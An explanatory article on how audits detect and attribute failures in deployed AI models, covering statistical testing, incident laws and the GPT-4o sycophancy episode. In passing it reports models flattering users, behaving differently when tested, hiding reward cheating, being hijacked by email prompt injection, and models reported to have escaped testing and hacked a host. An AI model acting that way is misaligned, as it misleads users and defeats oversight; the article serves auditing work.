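# How audits detect failures in deployed AI models and trace their causes

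## What an audit of a deployed AI model examines

An audit of an AI system is a systematic check of the system, or of the company behind it, against a stated claim, rule or standard. Many of these systems today are built on large language models, programs that learn to continue text from very large amounts of writing and are then trained further to act as assistants. People use them as chatbots and as agents, which can search the web, run code or make purchases for the user.

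Developers test these systems before release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives several reasons why such tests cannot establish how a system behaves in use. Controlled tests do not reproduce the variety of ways people use a product. A system can produce different outputs from the same input. Some models have also recognised that they were being tested, so they may behave differently after release.

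Auditors of a deployed system have to establish whether a harmful or unwanted behaviour occurs and, if so, why. Evidence that helps answer one of these questions often doesn't help answer the other. For example, a company can have thousands of transcripts of its chatbot insulting customers and still not know whether the insults come from the training data, a badly worded instruction or a recent software update.

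### The model and the system around it

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found no clear and consistent boundary between an AI model and an AI system. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training adjusts) and the architecture that arranges them, and that a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Similarly, under the European Union's AI Act, a model is an essential component of a system but needs additions such as a user interface to become one. A deployed system is therefore the model together with everything that shapes its output in use, including prompts, tools, filters, settings and servers.

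The boundary between model and system has had legal consequences. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an application named AlienChat of producing obscene materials. The court attributed the fault to the system rather than the underlying model, because system-level components had drawn out the behaviour. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data in its model's training set, then let the service return after OpenAI added disclosures. The disclosures changed the service, but the model may have retained what it learned from the personal data.

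A failure can start in any of the following layers, most of which Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, catalogue with examples:

- Pre-training data, the mass of text from which the model first learns. The *New York Times* discovered that one of OpenAI's models could reproduce many of its articles, because OpenAI had trained the model on them.
- Post-training data, the examples and the human or AI judgements that turn a text predictor into an assistant. If users reward agreeable answers over correct ones, the model learns to flatter.
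- Reward signals, the scores that a model's outputs receive in training and that the training then raises. Penalising a model for reasoning openly about cheating can lead it to hide the cheating.
- The system prompt, standing instructions that the developer or operator places before the user's message. In May 2025 a change to the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot of the company xAI, led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.
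- The harness, the software around the model that builds its prompts, manages its memory and runs its tools (Ezell and colleagues call it scaffolding). A coding agent may leave a bug in place because the harness does not pass on all the error messages.
- Serving infrastructure, the servers, chips and numerical software that run the model. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, notes that hosted models vary in their output even with the randomness setting at zero, because rounding in computer arithmetic depends on the order of operations, which can change with the number of requests that a server processes together.
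- The user's context: the request, the files and web pages that the model reads, and the tools within its reach. Security testers extracted private data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by planting instructions in an email, an attack known as prompt injection.

Ezell and colleagues add a category of "cognitive errors", such as misreading a request. These errors are the most immediate cause of the harm, but they arise from the system and its context, so an investigator has to examine both to explain why the model misunderstood the user.

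### What counts as a failure

A behaviour counts as a failure only if someone has specified what the system should do. According to *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), an audit weighs evidence against a specified claim, a scope (which components the audit covers) and criteria for deciding whether the evidence supports the claim. Auditors can disagree about the criteria, and the best-known example involves a system older and much simpler than today's chatbots.

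COMPAS, a commercial tool sold by Northpointe, scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the two years after they were scored. Among people who did not reoffend, the tool had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among people who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants.

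Northpointe analysed the same data and rejected ProPublica's conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. It alleged technical errors, including misspecified regression models, but the main dispute was over which measure to use. Northpointe looked at the proportion of people flagged by the tool who went on to reoffend. On ProPublica's own figures, this was 63% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants, which is close to equal.

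Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that a tool which passes Northpointe's test will generally fail ProPublica's. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends. Let PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of flagged people who reoffend, FPR (false positive rate) the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags, and FNR (false negative rate) the share of reoffenders whom it misses. The four quantities obey an identity:

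FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In the Broward data, the reoffending rate (p) was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If a tool had a positive predictive value (PPV) of 60% and a false negative rate (FNR) of 35% in both groups, the identity implies that its false positive rate would be about 45% for black defendants and 28% for white defendants. As long as reoffending rates differ and some flags are wrong, no adjustment can equalise all three measures.

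So both parties could be right about the numbers, and the data could not show which definition of fairness to use. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and says the harm depends on how the score is used. Unequal false positive rates are a serious concern when a high score leads to a stricter penalty, but they have a different effect when it leads to help.

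Auditors of language models often have less precise criteria for judging failure. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) observe that fairness has some numerical rules, such as the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines, which compares the rates at which employers select members of different groups. They write that much work on AI safety, by contrast, proceeds as if "we know unsafe behavior when we see it".

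### Detection and attribution

Detection means establishing that a behaviour occurs and how often. ProPublica's error rates are a detection result. They show a gap but do not explain it. Chouldechova's identity shows that any imperfect tool with equal PPVs would have produced some gap, regardless of what defendants were asked.

Attribution means establishing which factor caused a behaviour, in the sense that changing the factor would change the behaviour. Epidemiologists have long used this idea. Pearce and Vandenbroucke (2020), in *Educational note*, quote a definition by MacMahon and Pugh on which an association is presumptively causal if altering the cause would have changed the effect. For an AI system the definition becomes a subtraction:

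effect of factor A = failure rate as observed − failure rate with A changed and all else fixed

Suppose a support chatbot gives wrong refund advice in 6% of conversations. Its operator restores last month's system prompt, changing nothing else, and the rate falls to 2%. The new prompt accounts for four of the six percentage points. Engineers call this kind of experiment an ablation.

An auditor who measures a cause's effect by subtraction has to state what was changed. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, discusses the equivalent figure in public health, which researchers express as a share of the total risk. She argues that reducing obesity through diet, gene therapy or liposuction would affect mortality differently, so the number of deaths "due to" obesity depends on which intervention is meant. In the refund case, replacing the prompt with last month's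 version, a blank prompt or a corrected one would give three different answers, so an auditor who reports that "the prompt caused it" also needs to say which replacement was used.

Many published explanations of agent failures involve no such experiment. Instead, a person or another model reads the record of a finished run and names the cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a label obtained this way cannot distinguish a cause from something that happened alongside the failure. Their example is ActBench, a collection of attacks on AI agents. In 84.9% of 9,199 runs in which the attack succeeded, the malicious content had reached the agent through a service's response rather than a local file, but 84.6% of the labelled test tasks delivered the attack by that route. After adjustment for the type of behaviour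 and attack, the odds ratio between the two routes was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data do not show that either route is worse.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp want investigators to pause an agent's run partway, change one thing in the history the agent sees, and let the run continue. Keeping everything else fixed takes care. In a test that used a fixed script instead of a model, they saved 24 intermediate states of an environment whose tools failed at random, then restarted from copies. When the tools failed 20% of the time, copies of the same state always agreed with one another, but for 20 of the 24 states they departed from the original run. The saved states did not include the current position in the stream of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original run.

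### Why shares of blame need not add up

Suppose a company changes its assistant's reward signal and system prompt in the same week. With neither change, the assistant never gives a certain dangerous answer. With either change alone, it gives that answer in 1% of conversations, and with both, in 10%.

With changes A and B both in place, the system fails 10% of the time. Undoing either change alone lowers the rate to 1%, so each appears to account for nine points, which adds up to 18 points of a ten-point failure rate. Adding either change alone to the clean system raises the rate by only one point, which leaves eight of the ten points attributed to neither. The totals don't add up to ten because most of these failures need both changes, so removing either one prevents them.

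Pearce and Greenland (2023) give a medical example of this pattern in *On causal and preventive interdependence*. Of 1,000 people exposed to both asbestos and smoking, 35 develop lung cancer. One case would have occurred anyway, four come from asbestos alone, nine from smoking alone, and 21 need both. Removing smoking would prevent 30 cases and removing asbestos would prevent 25. These add up to more than 35 because the 21 cases that need both exposures are counted twice.

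Shah's remedy for agents is the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Change A contributes one point if it comes before B and nine if it comes after, so its average is five. B also gets five, and the total is ten. In a simulated run that went wrong only if two particular steps both failed, Shah's method gave those steps 0.44 and 0.45, close to an even split of the true total of 0.91. Levine, citing the statistician Kempthorne, considers it meaningless to divide causation among factors that act jointly. Her scepticism seems right for the engineer who must repair the assistant. The four measured rates are more useful than any shares computed from them, because undoing either change removes nine tenths of the failures and no available repair corresponds to "five points".

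In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues recount that, according to the company, several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the flattery in combination. Investigators can also report that they have not isolated a cause. *CARE* (2026) sets out a procedure for deployed customer-service agents. It calls for replays that vary the model, the instructions and the tools independently where feasible, and it labels cases that the replays do not resolve "multi-cause or unknown".

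### Who audits, and with what access

Such experiments require control over the factor being tested, and few auditors control every layer. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible outputs, logs, or reasoning traces (the working that a model writes before its answer). White-box access adds the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate values the model computes while processing an input.

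Papers define the access levels differently, especially "grey-box". Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, use "grey-box" only for access to deployment records, such as logs, prompts and tool calls, and count training data as part of white-box access. *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (2026) uses the term for evaluations that draw on knowledge of the client organisation and its users, even if the model itself is completely closed. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* classes code, documentation and training data separately, as "outside-the-box" access.

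Vadlamani and colleagues distinguish five kinds of auditor by the access that they typically have:

| Auditor | Usual access | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| Internal teams | White-box | Examine training data and pipelines; attack the system to find weaknesses |
| Contracted third parties | Grey-box | Review documentation and test methods; run safety and fairness tests under controlled access |
| Regulators | Grey-box or white-box | Check compliance with safety, privacy and consumer rules; review logs |
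| Outside researchers and civil society | Black-box | Probe inputs and outputs for bias and unsafe behaviour |
| Users | Black-box | Report failures met in everyday use |

Internal teams have the most access to a model but the least independence. Diakopoulos (2026) suggests in *Auditing AI Behavior* that a product team's examination of its own product is better called "evaluation" or "assurance" than an audit. Researchers disagree about how much access is enough. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites some who treat black-box access as a necessary minimum and others who consider it insufficient for a rigorous audit.

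Dehghantanha and Homayoun use an invented incident to show how access affects what an investigator can find. A financial firm deploys an assistant built on another company's model, and over several weeks the assistant starts to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The cause could be poisoned training data, a corrupted entry in the assistant's document store, a prompt injection, a model update or a weak check on transactions. The model's provider can test the training data. The firm can compare logs, prompts and stored documents, and can replay the parts it controls, but it cannot look inside the model. A regulator who arrives afterwards sees only the harmful outputs, and must probe the system from outside or study a substitute model built to imitate it, with much less confidence in the result. Vadlamani and colleagues are less pessimistic about regulators' access, and the difference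 may depend on whether a regulator can compel the provider to cooperate. Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider the firm's position the most common in practice, and the one from which investigators most often first detect an incident.

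## How failures come to light in live use

An audit of a deployed system usually begins because someone noticed a problem. Users complain, employees raise doubts, a company searches its production traffic (the conversations that pass through the live product), a trial release to a small share of users goes badly, or somebody files an incident report. Each of these channels misses some failures. OpenAI had most of these channels in place in April 2025, when it released the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, but it recognised the problem only after the full release.

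### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A week after the release, OpenAI published a postmortem, a developer's account of an incident and its causes. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that engineers test many small changes to the training process separately, combine them in a single model, and then evaluate that model for launch.

The update did well in offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions without involving users. These covered areas such as mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. No launch test measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, although OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according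 to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving different users different versions of the model and comparing their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company tested several candidate versions, and users preferred one that staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

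A trial release shows how a model performs with real users before most people are exposed to it, but the company sees only what it chose to measure. In this case, flattery could improve every measure. People tend to like being agreed with, so a trial that measures approval will favour an overly agreeable model. Frequent use was also a doubtful sign of success. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had earlier followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those with the worst mental and social outcomes were, on average, the heaviest users. That doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, but it does mean a company can't assume that frequent users are doing well.

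The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH and thought it "felt off" because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. Accounts differ on how clearly the team identified the problem. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told the *Times* that the team had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on good test results over a few people's impressions, which it later called "the wrong call".

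The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained right away. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Other reports were more alarming. In one described in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to hear radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT congratulated the user for speaking the truth. OpenAI responded on Sunday night by changing the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

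The rollback did not remove the whole problem. The restored version, GG, dated from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote publicly that the "last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. In March, Altman and other leaders had already received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Those conversations predated HH, so HH cannot have caused them.

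### The explanation OpenAI gave

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, changes to memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user between conversations) and fresher data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

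An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary signal has three quarters of the weight, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.725 to 0.675. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.65, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

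Other accounts are more definite about the cause or add further factors. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's teams identified "the culprit" as training that had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Georgetown Law quotes an OpenAI model designer as saying that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

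None of these accounts includes an ablation. The rollback comes closest, but it undid every change in the update at once, so it can point to the update as the cause but not to any one change in it. OpenAI had also altered the system prompt the night before, so any improvement on Monday is harder to credit to the rollback alone. To separate the causes, the company would have had to train versions that each left out one change, or a pair of changes, and score them all for sycophancy. In April its launch process had no test for sycophancy, which let the failure through and also made it harder to explain.

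OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to that process and would let behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a launch even when the user trial looked good. It planned an optional "alpha" stage in which volunteers would try some models early, and it promised to announce even small updates and list their known limitations. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had said it was revising how it used feedback so that users' long-term satisfaction counted heavily.

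Outsiders could not check most of this. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. Better evidence exists for the next default model, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the organisation Common Sense Media compared it with GPT-4o and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

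### Complaints from users and warnings from staff

The April complaints worked quickly because the flattery was obvious and affected almost anyone who opened ChatGPT. Complaints are much less useful when the people affected are content. Someone who believes a chatbot's claim that he has discovered a revolutionary formula has no reason to report it, and the March emails came from people who were delighted. Reporters at the *Times* later went looking for cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT and found nearly 50, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Complaints also don't show how common a fault is, since a thousand of them could come from a common fault or from a rare one that attracted publicity.

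Staff can raise an alarm first because they use a model before its release. In 2020, about two years before ChatGPT existed, OpenAI policy researcher Gretchen Krueger tested how the company's language model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. She found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance, and later said the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". But a few testers see only a small number of conversations, and their impression that something seems wrong is hard to defend against a favourable statistic.

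There is little good evidence on how long failures take to detect. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) examined 36 publicly documented failures and found that 19 triggered no monitoring alert and were discovered through audits, manual review or complaints. The median time to detection was two hours for infrastructure failures, such as a crashed server, 72 hours for safety and compliance failures, and 720 hours (30 days) for failures of the evaluation process itself, though there were only five of these. The figures are rough. Bajaj drew the cases from court documents, regulatory filings, company postmortems and press reports, which over-represent severe incidents. The sources also include the inquiry into the UK Post Office's Horizon system, which is accounting software, not a language model.

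The pattern is still plausible, because a fluent but wrong answer, unlike a crashed server, produces no error message. In March 2023, developers noticed that GPT-4 was following instructions differently. Bajaj puts the delay in detection at about 168 hours, and the evidence came from posts on developer forums.

### Searching the conversations themselves

A company that stores its users' conversations has a much fuller record of failures than complaints provide. It can count how often a failure occurs, compare one week with the next, and find affected users who never reported it. Once it has a working classifier (a program that sorts conversations into categories), it can also search new conversations as they arrive.

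A company that monitors live use still has to decide what to search for. In early 2025 OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company was not yet searching for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so it did not see how many disturbing conversations were happening, even though the transcripts were on its servers for months.

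After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI analyzed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, and possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%, or about 1.2 million. Mental health professionals told the *Times* that OpenAI might be understating the risk, since 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. The analysis detected these signs but did not establish their cause. Some people have psychosis whether or not they use a chatbot, so to find out what ChatGPT contributed, an auditor would need a comparison, for example between similar users who had received different versions of the model.

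Searching conversations also intrudes on privacy, and no team could read more than a tiny fraction of them. A model can summarise the conversations instead. Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in 2024, extracts the general topic of each conversation without identifying details, groups similar conversations, and shows analysts a description of each group above a minimum size. Analysts can then find patterns that nobody had thought to search for. However, the minimum size that protects individual users also hides rare behaviour, and a summary of what people asked about may not show that the answers were flattering.

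### Why most alarms for rare behaviour are false

A classifier's accuracy can be a poor guide to how useful its alarms are. Take one with a sensitivity of 99%, meaning that it flags 99% of the conversations that contain the behaviour, and a false alarm rate of 1%, meaning that it wrongly flags 1% of the others. Suppose the behaviour occurs in one conversation in 10,000. In a million conversations the classifier would produce these results:

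| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour present | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Behaviour absent | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Of the 10,098 flags, 99 are correct, which is about 100 false alarms for each true one. The share of flags that are correct, called the positive predictive value, is therefore slightly under 1%. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each flag, finding the 99 cases would take about 840 hours.

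The general formula, with b as the base rate (how common the behaviour is), s as the sensitivity and f as the false alarm rate, is:

positive predictive value = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

The false alarms in the second term of the denominator far outnumber the true ones when b is very small, but hardly matter when b is large. If flattery had appeared in 30% of conversations after the April update, about 98% of the same classifier's flags would have been correct. An ordinary sycophancy monitor could therefore have caught a failure that widespread, while even an excellent monitor would have difficulty detecting a behaviour that appears in one conversation in 10,000.

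Running a second classifier with the same error rates on the 10,098 flagged conversations would leave about 98 true cases and 100 false ones, if the two classifiers made mistakes independently. But classifiers built on similar models may well wrongly flag the same conversations, such as a novelist's dialogue or a student's question about psychosis.

Low base rates also distort estimates of how common a behaviour is. The classifier in the example flags 1.0098% of all conversations, and it would flag 1% even if the behaviour never occurred. An auditor can subtract the expected false alarms, but only if their rate is known very precisely. An auditor who thought the rate was 0.9% instead of 1% would conclude that the behaviour was about 11 times as common as it really was. OpenAI's estimate of 0.07% may have the same problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give no error rates for it, and if the method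 wrongly flagged just 0.05% of users, false alarms would make up most of the total.

### What developers must report by law

Incident reports can carry news of a failure beyond the company where it happened. Two US states have made some of them compulsory for frontier developers, meaning those that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. California's law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, whose text the New York State Senate has published, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require reports of a "critical safety incident", which they define as any of the following:

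- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving help with weapons of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model evading control
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
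- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Most of the failures that users complain about are well below these thresholds. The GPT-4o update probably would not have met them, because the model was flattering its users, not deceiving its developer, and probably no one would call this a loss of control.

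A serious security incident can fall outside the definition. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's own models had escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had since asked California to toughen SB 53, which it once opposed. The law did not cover the hack, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Going by the statute's wording, the reason may be that an unsupervised cyberattack counts as catastrophic only if it harms more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

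The two laws differ mainly in speed, as the law firm Davis Polk notes in its comparison:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe so |
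| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
| Maximum penalty for large developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |

In both states the deadline starts when the developer discovers the failure, so neither law limits how long a failure can go unnoticed. California tries to shorten that period by protecting employees who work on the risk of critical incidents. Developers may not punish these employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send the employee monthly updates. An employee worried that a model flatters its users would get little help from these provisions.

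Members of the public can also report incidents. In California, they do so through a portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The agencies must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. Both states exempt the reports from public records laws. They will publish information from the reports each year, California from 2027 and New York from 2028, but only in anonymised, aggregated form, so researchers will need another source to study a particular incident.

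Both laws require a report to include the same four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies as critical, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Neither requires a cause. A developer could include one in the description, but it doesn't have to investigate, and neither law requires an independent audit that might do so. The short deadlines make this partly understandable, because few companies could run the necessary experiments in 72 hours. But the laws don't require an explanation later either. A developer that learns more after filing "may file an amended report", but doesn't have to.

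## Testing a live model statistically from the outside

An auditor who cannot read a company's stored conversations or incident reports can still query the live system and count the failures, which requires only black-box access. The auditor can then use a hypothesis test, which starts from a claim called the null hypothesis, such as "this chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in at most 1% of conversations". The auditor rejects the claim if the observed answers would be very unlikely were it true. Before testing, the auditor chooses a significance level, written α, which is the highest acceptable probability of rejecting a true claim and is often set at 5%.

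### How many queries a rare failure takes

Suppose a system fails on each query with probability p, and the queries are independent, so that one result has no bearing on the next. The probability that n queries in a row all pass is (1 − p)^n. An auditor who wants at least a 1 − δ chance of seeing one or more failures needs this probability to be no larger than δ. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n ≤ δ, and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives:

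n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p)

To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 queries, an auditor needs about 30,000 queries (p = 0.0001, δ = 0.05).

| Failure rate | Queries for a 95% chance of seeing it | Queries for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

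An auditor needs about 3/p queries to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure that occurs at rate p. Similarly, an auditor who sees no failures in n queries can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 300 queries without a failure, that limit is about 1%. For a product that handles a million conversations a day, a rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 10,000 failures daily.

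In practice, testing usually takes more work, because somebody has to recognise the failure. If a classifier catches only half of the failures, the auditor needs about 60,000 queries instead of 30,000. False alarms can also far outnumber failures this rare, as in a search of stored conversations.

The rate p also depends on which queries the auditor sends. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice only late in long conversations may never fail on short test questions, however many the auditor tries. The auditor also has to know which failure to count, so finding failures that nobody has identified requires searching for them as well as testing.

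### Why repeated checking breaks an ordinary test

An ordinary 5% test limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% for one look at the data, at a sample size fixed in advance. An auditor watching a live system will want to look more often. If the auditor runs a fresh 5% test every day on a system that meets its claim, the chance of at least one false alarm within 20 days is about 64% (1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64).

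Most tests produce a p-value, the probability of getting results at least as extreme as those observed if the claim being tested is true. The tester rejects the claim when the p-value falls below a threshold, α. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) explains that a tester who adds each day's results to the earlier ones, recalculates the p-value, and stops once it is low enough is, in typical cases, certain to reject a true claim eventually. Statisticians call this "sampling to a foregone conclusion".

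An ordinary test is also hard to continue after an inconclusive result. In one of Ramdas and Wang's examples, a scientist tosses a coin 280 times and will call it biased if at least 154 tosses land heads. If only 150 do, the scientist can't toss it another 50 times and test again at the same 5% level, because the first test already had a 5% chance of calling a fair coin biased and a second test would increase that chance.

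### Testing by betting

An alternative is to treat the test as a series of bets with imaginary money. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the company's claim that the failure rate is at most p0. After each query, the wealth changes as follows:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ(X − p0))

Here X is 1 if the answer is a failure and 0 if it is acceptable, and λ is the size of the bet, which can range from 0 to 1/p0. The upper limit keeps the wealth from going below zero.

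If the true failure rate is p, the average multiplier is 1 + λ(p − p0). When the company's claim is true, p is no higher than p0, so the average multiplier is at most 1 and the auditor cannot expect to make money. Under Ville's inequality, the probability of the wealth ever reaching 1/α is then at most α. For example, if α is 0.05, the threshold is 20. If an auditor who stops betting at 20 got there more than one time in 20, the average final wealth would be above the starting wealth of 1, which is impossible in a game with no expected profit. The auditor can therefore check the wealth after every query, stop at any time, and reject the claim if the wealth has reached 1/α.

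Suppose an auditor tests the claim that a system fails at most 1% of the time (p0 = 0.01), with λ = 20 and α = 0.05. Each failure multiplies the wealth by 1 + 20 × 0.99 = 20.8, and each acceptable answer multiplies it by 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8. After ten queries with two failures, the wealth is 20.8² × 0.8⁸, or about 73. The threshold is 1/0.05 = 20, so the auditor rejects the claim. A failure on the first query would also have been enough to reject it, because the wealth would have risen to 20.8. A system that really fails 1% of the time will fail on its first query in only one audit in a hundred.

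The size of the bet, λ, affects how quickly the auditor can catch a false claim. A λ of 20 works best if the true failure rate is about 21%. If the rate is 5%, still five times the claimed maximum, twenty queries produce one failure on average, and the wealth falls to 20.8 × 0.8¹⁹, or about 0.3. With λ = 4, the same twenty queries would more than double the starting wealth, and the auditor would typically reach 20 after roughly 70 queries.

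The auditor doesn't need to know the right λ at the start. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) shows that the guarantee still holds if the auditor changes λ after every observation, as long as each bet depends only on earlier results. So the auditor can bet cautiously at first and adjust as failures appear.

Betting in the other direction tests the opposite claim, that the failure rate is at least p0. The largest such bet is λ = −1/(1 − p0), which stakes all the wealth on the next answer being acceptable. Each acceptable answer multiplies the wealth by 1/(1 − p0), and a single failure reduces it to zero. If p0 is 1 in 10,000, the wealth reaches 20 after 29,956 acceptable answers in a row, the same number the sample-size formula gives. With a smaller bet, the test can continue after an occasional failure, but it takes more queries.

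Different auditors can also combine their evidence by multiplying their wealth. If a university team finishes with a wealth of 6 and a regulator then starts a new audit and reaches 4, the combined wealth is 24, which is enough to reject the claim at the 5% level even though neither audit was conclusive alone. According to Ramdas and Wang, this is valid even if the second team started only because the first result looked promising. But every team has to report its losses as well as its gains.

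### Checking a model against its certified version

A regulator might certify a model after thorough tests and later want to know whether the company still serves a model that behaves the same way. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, adapted testing by betting to this problem. Their auditor sends each prompt to both the certified version and the live one. A scoring function gives each answer a number from 0 to 1, for example for how toxic it is. A small neural network then bets that it can tell the two sets of scores apart, using only what it learned in earlier rounds:

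multiplier = (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

The scores of the certified and live answers are b and b′, and φ is the network's output, which must stay between −½ and ½. The tolerance, ε, is how much change the auditor will accept. When ε is zero, any difference in the distribution of scores counts. A higher ε reduces the return on each bet, so the wealth grows only if the difference is large enough to outweigh that reduction.

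To test the method, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned away the safety training of three small open models, from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, and saved ten checkpoints of each. With α at 5% and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the checkpoints closest to the original Llama model in almost 80% of runs, and it needed fewer prompts for checkpoints that had changed more. When they compared each original model with itself, the test raised a false alarm in fewer than 5% of runs.

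They also trained the Llama model on ordinary tasks, such as describing computer code, which made it more toxic. One of these versions was even more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. Whether the test detected the changes depended on the tolerance, ε. At ε = 0.0038, the difference produced by changing only the original model's sampling settings, the test caught all five retrained versions every time. When ε was high enough to allow all but drastic changes, the test stopped flagging the retrained versions.

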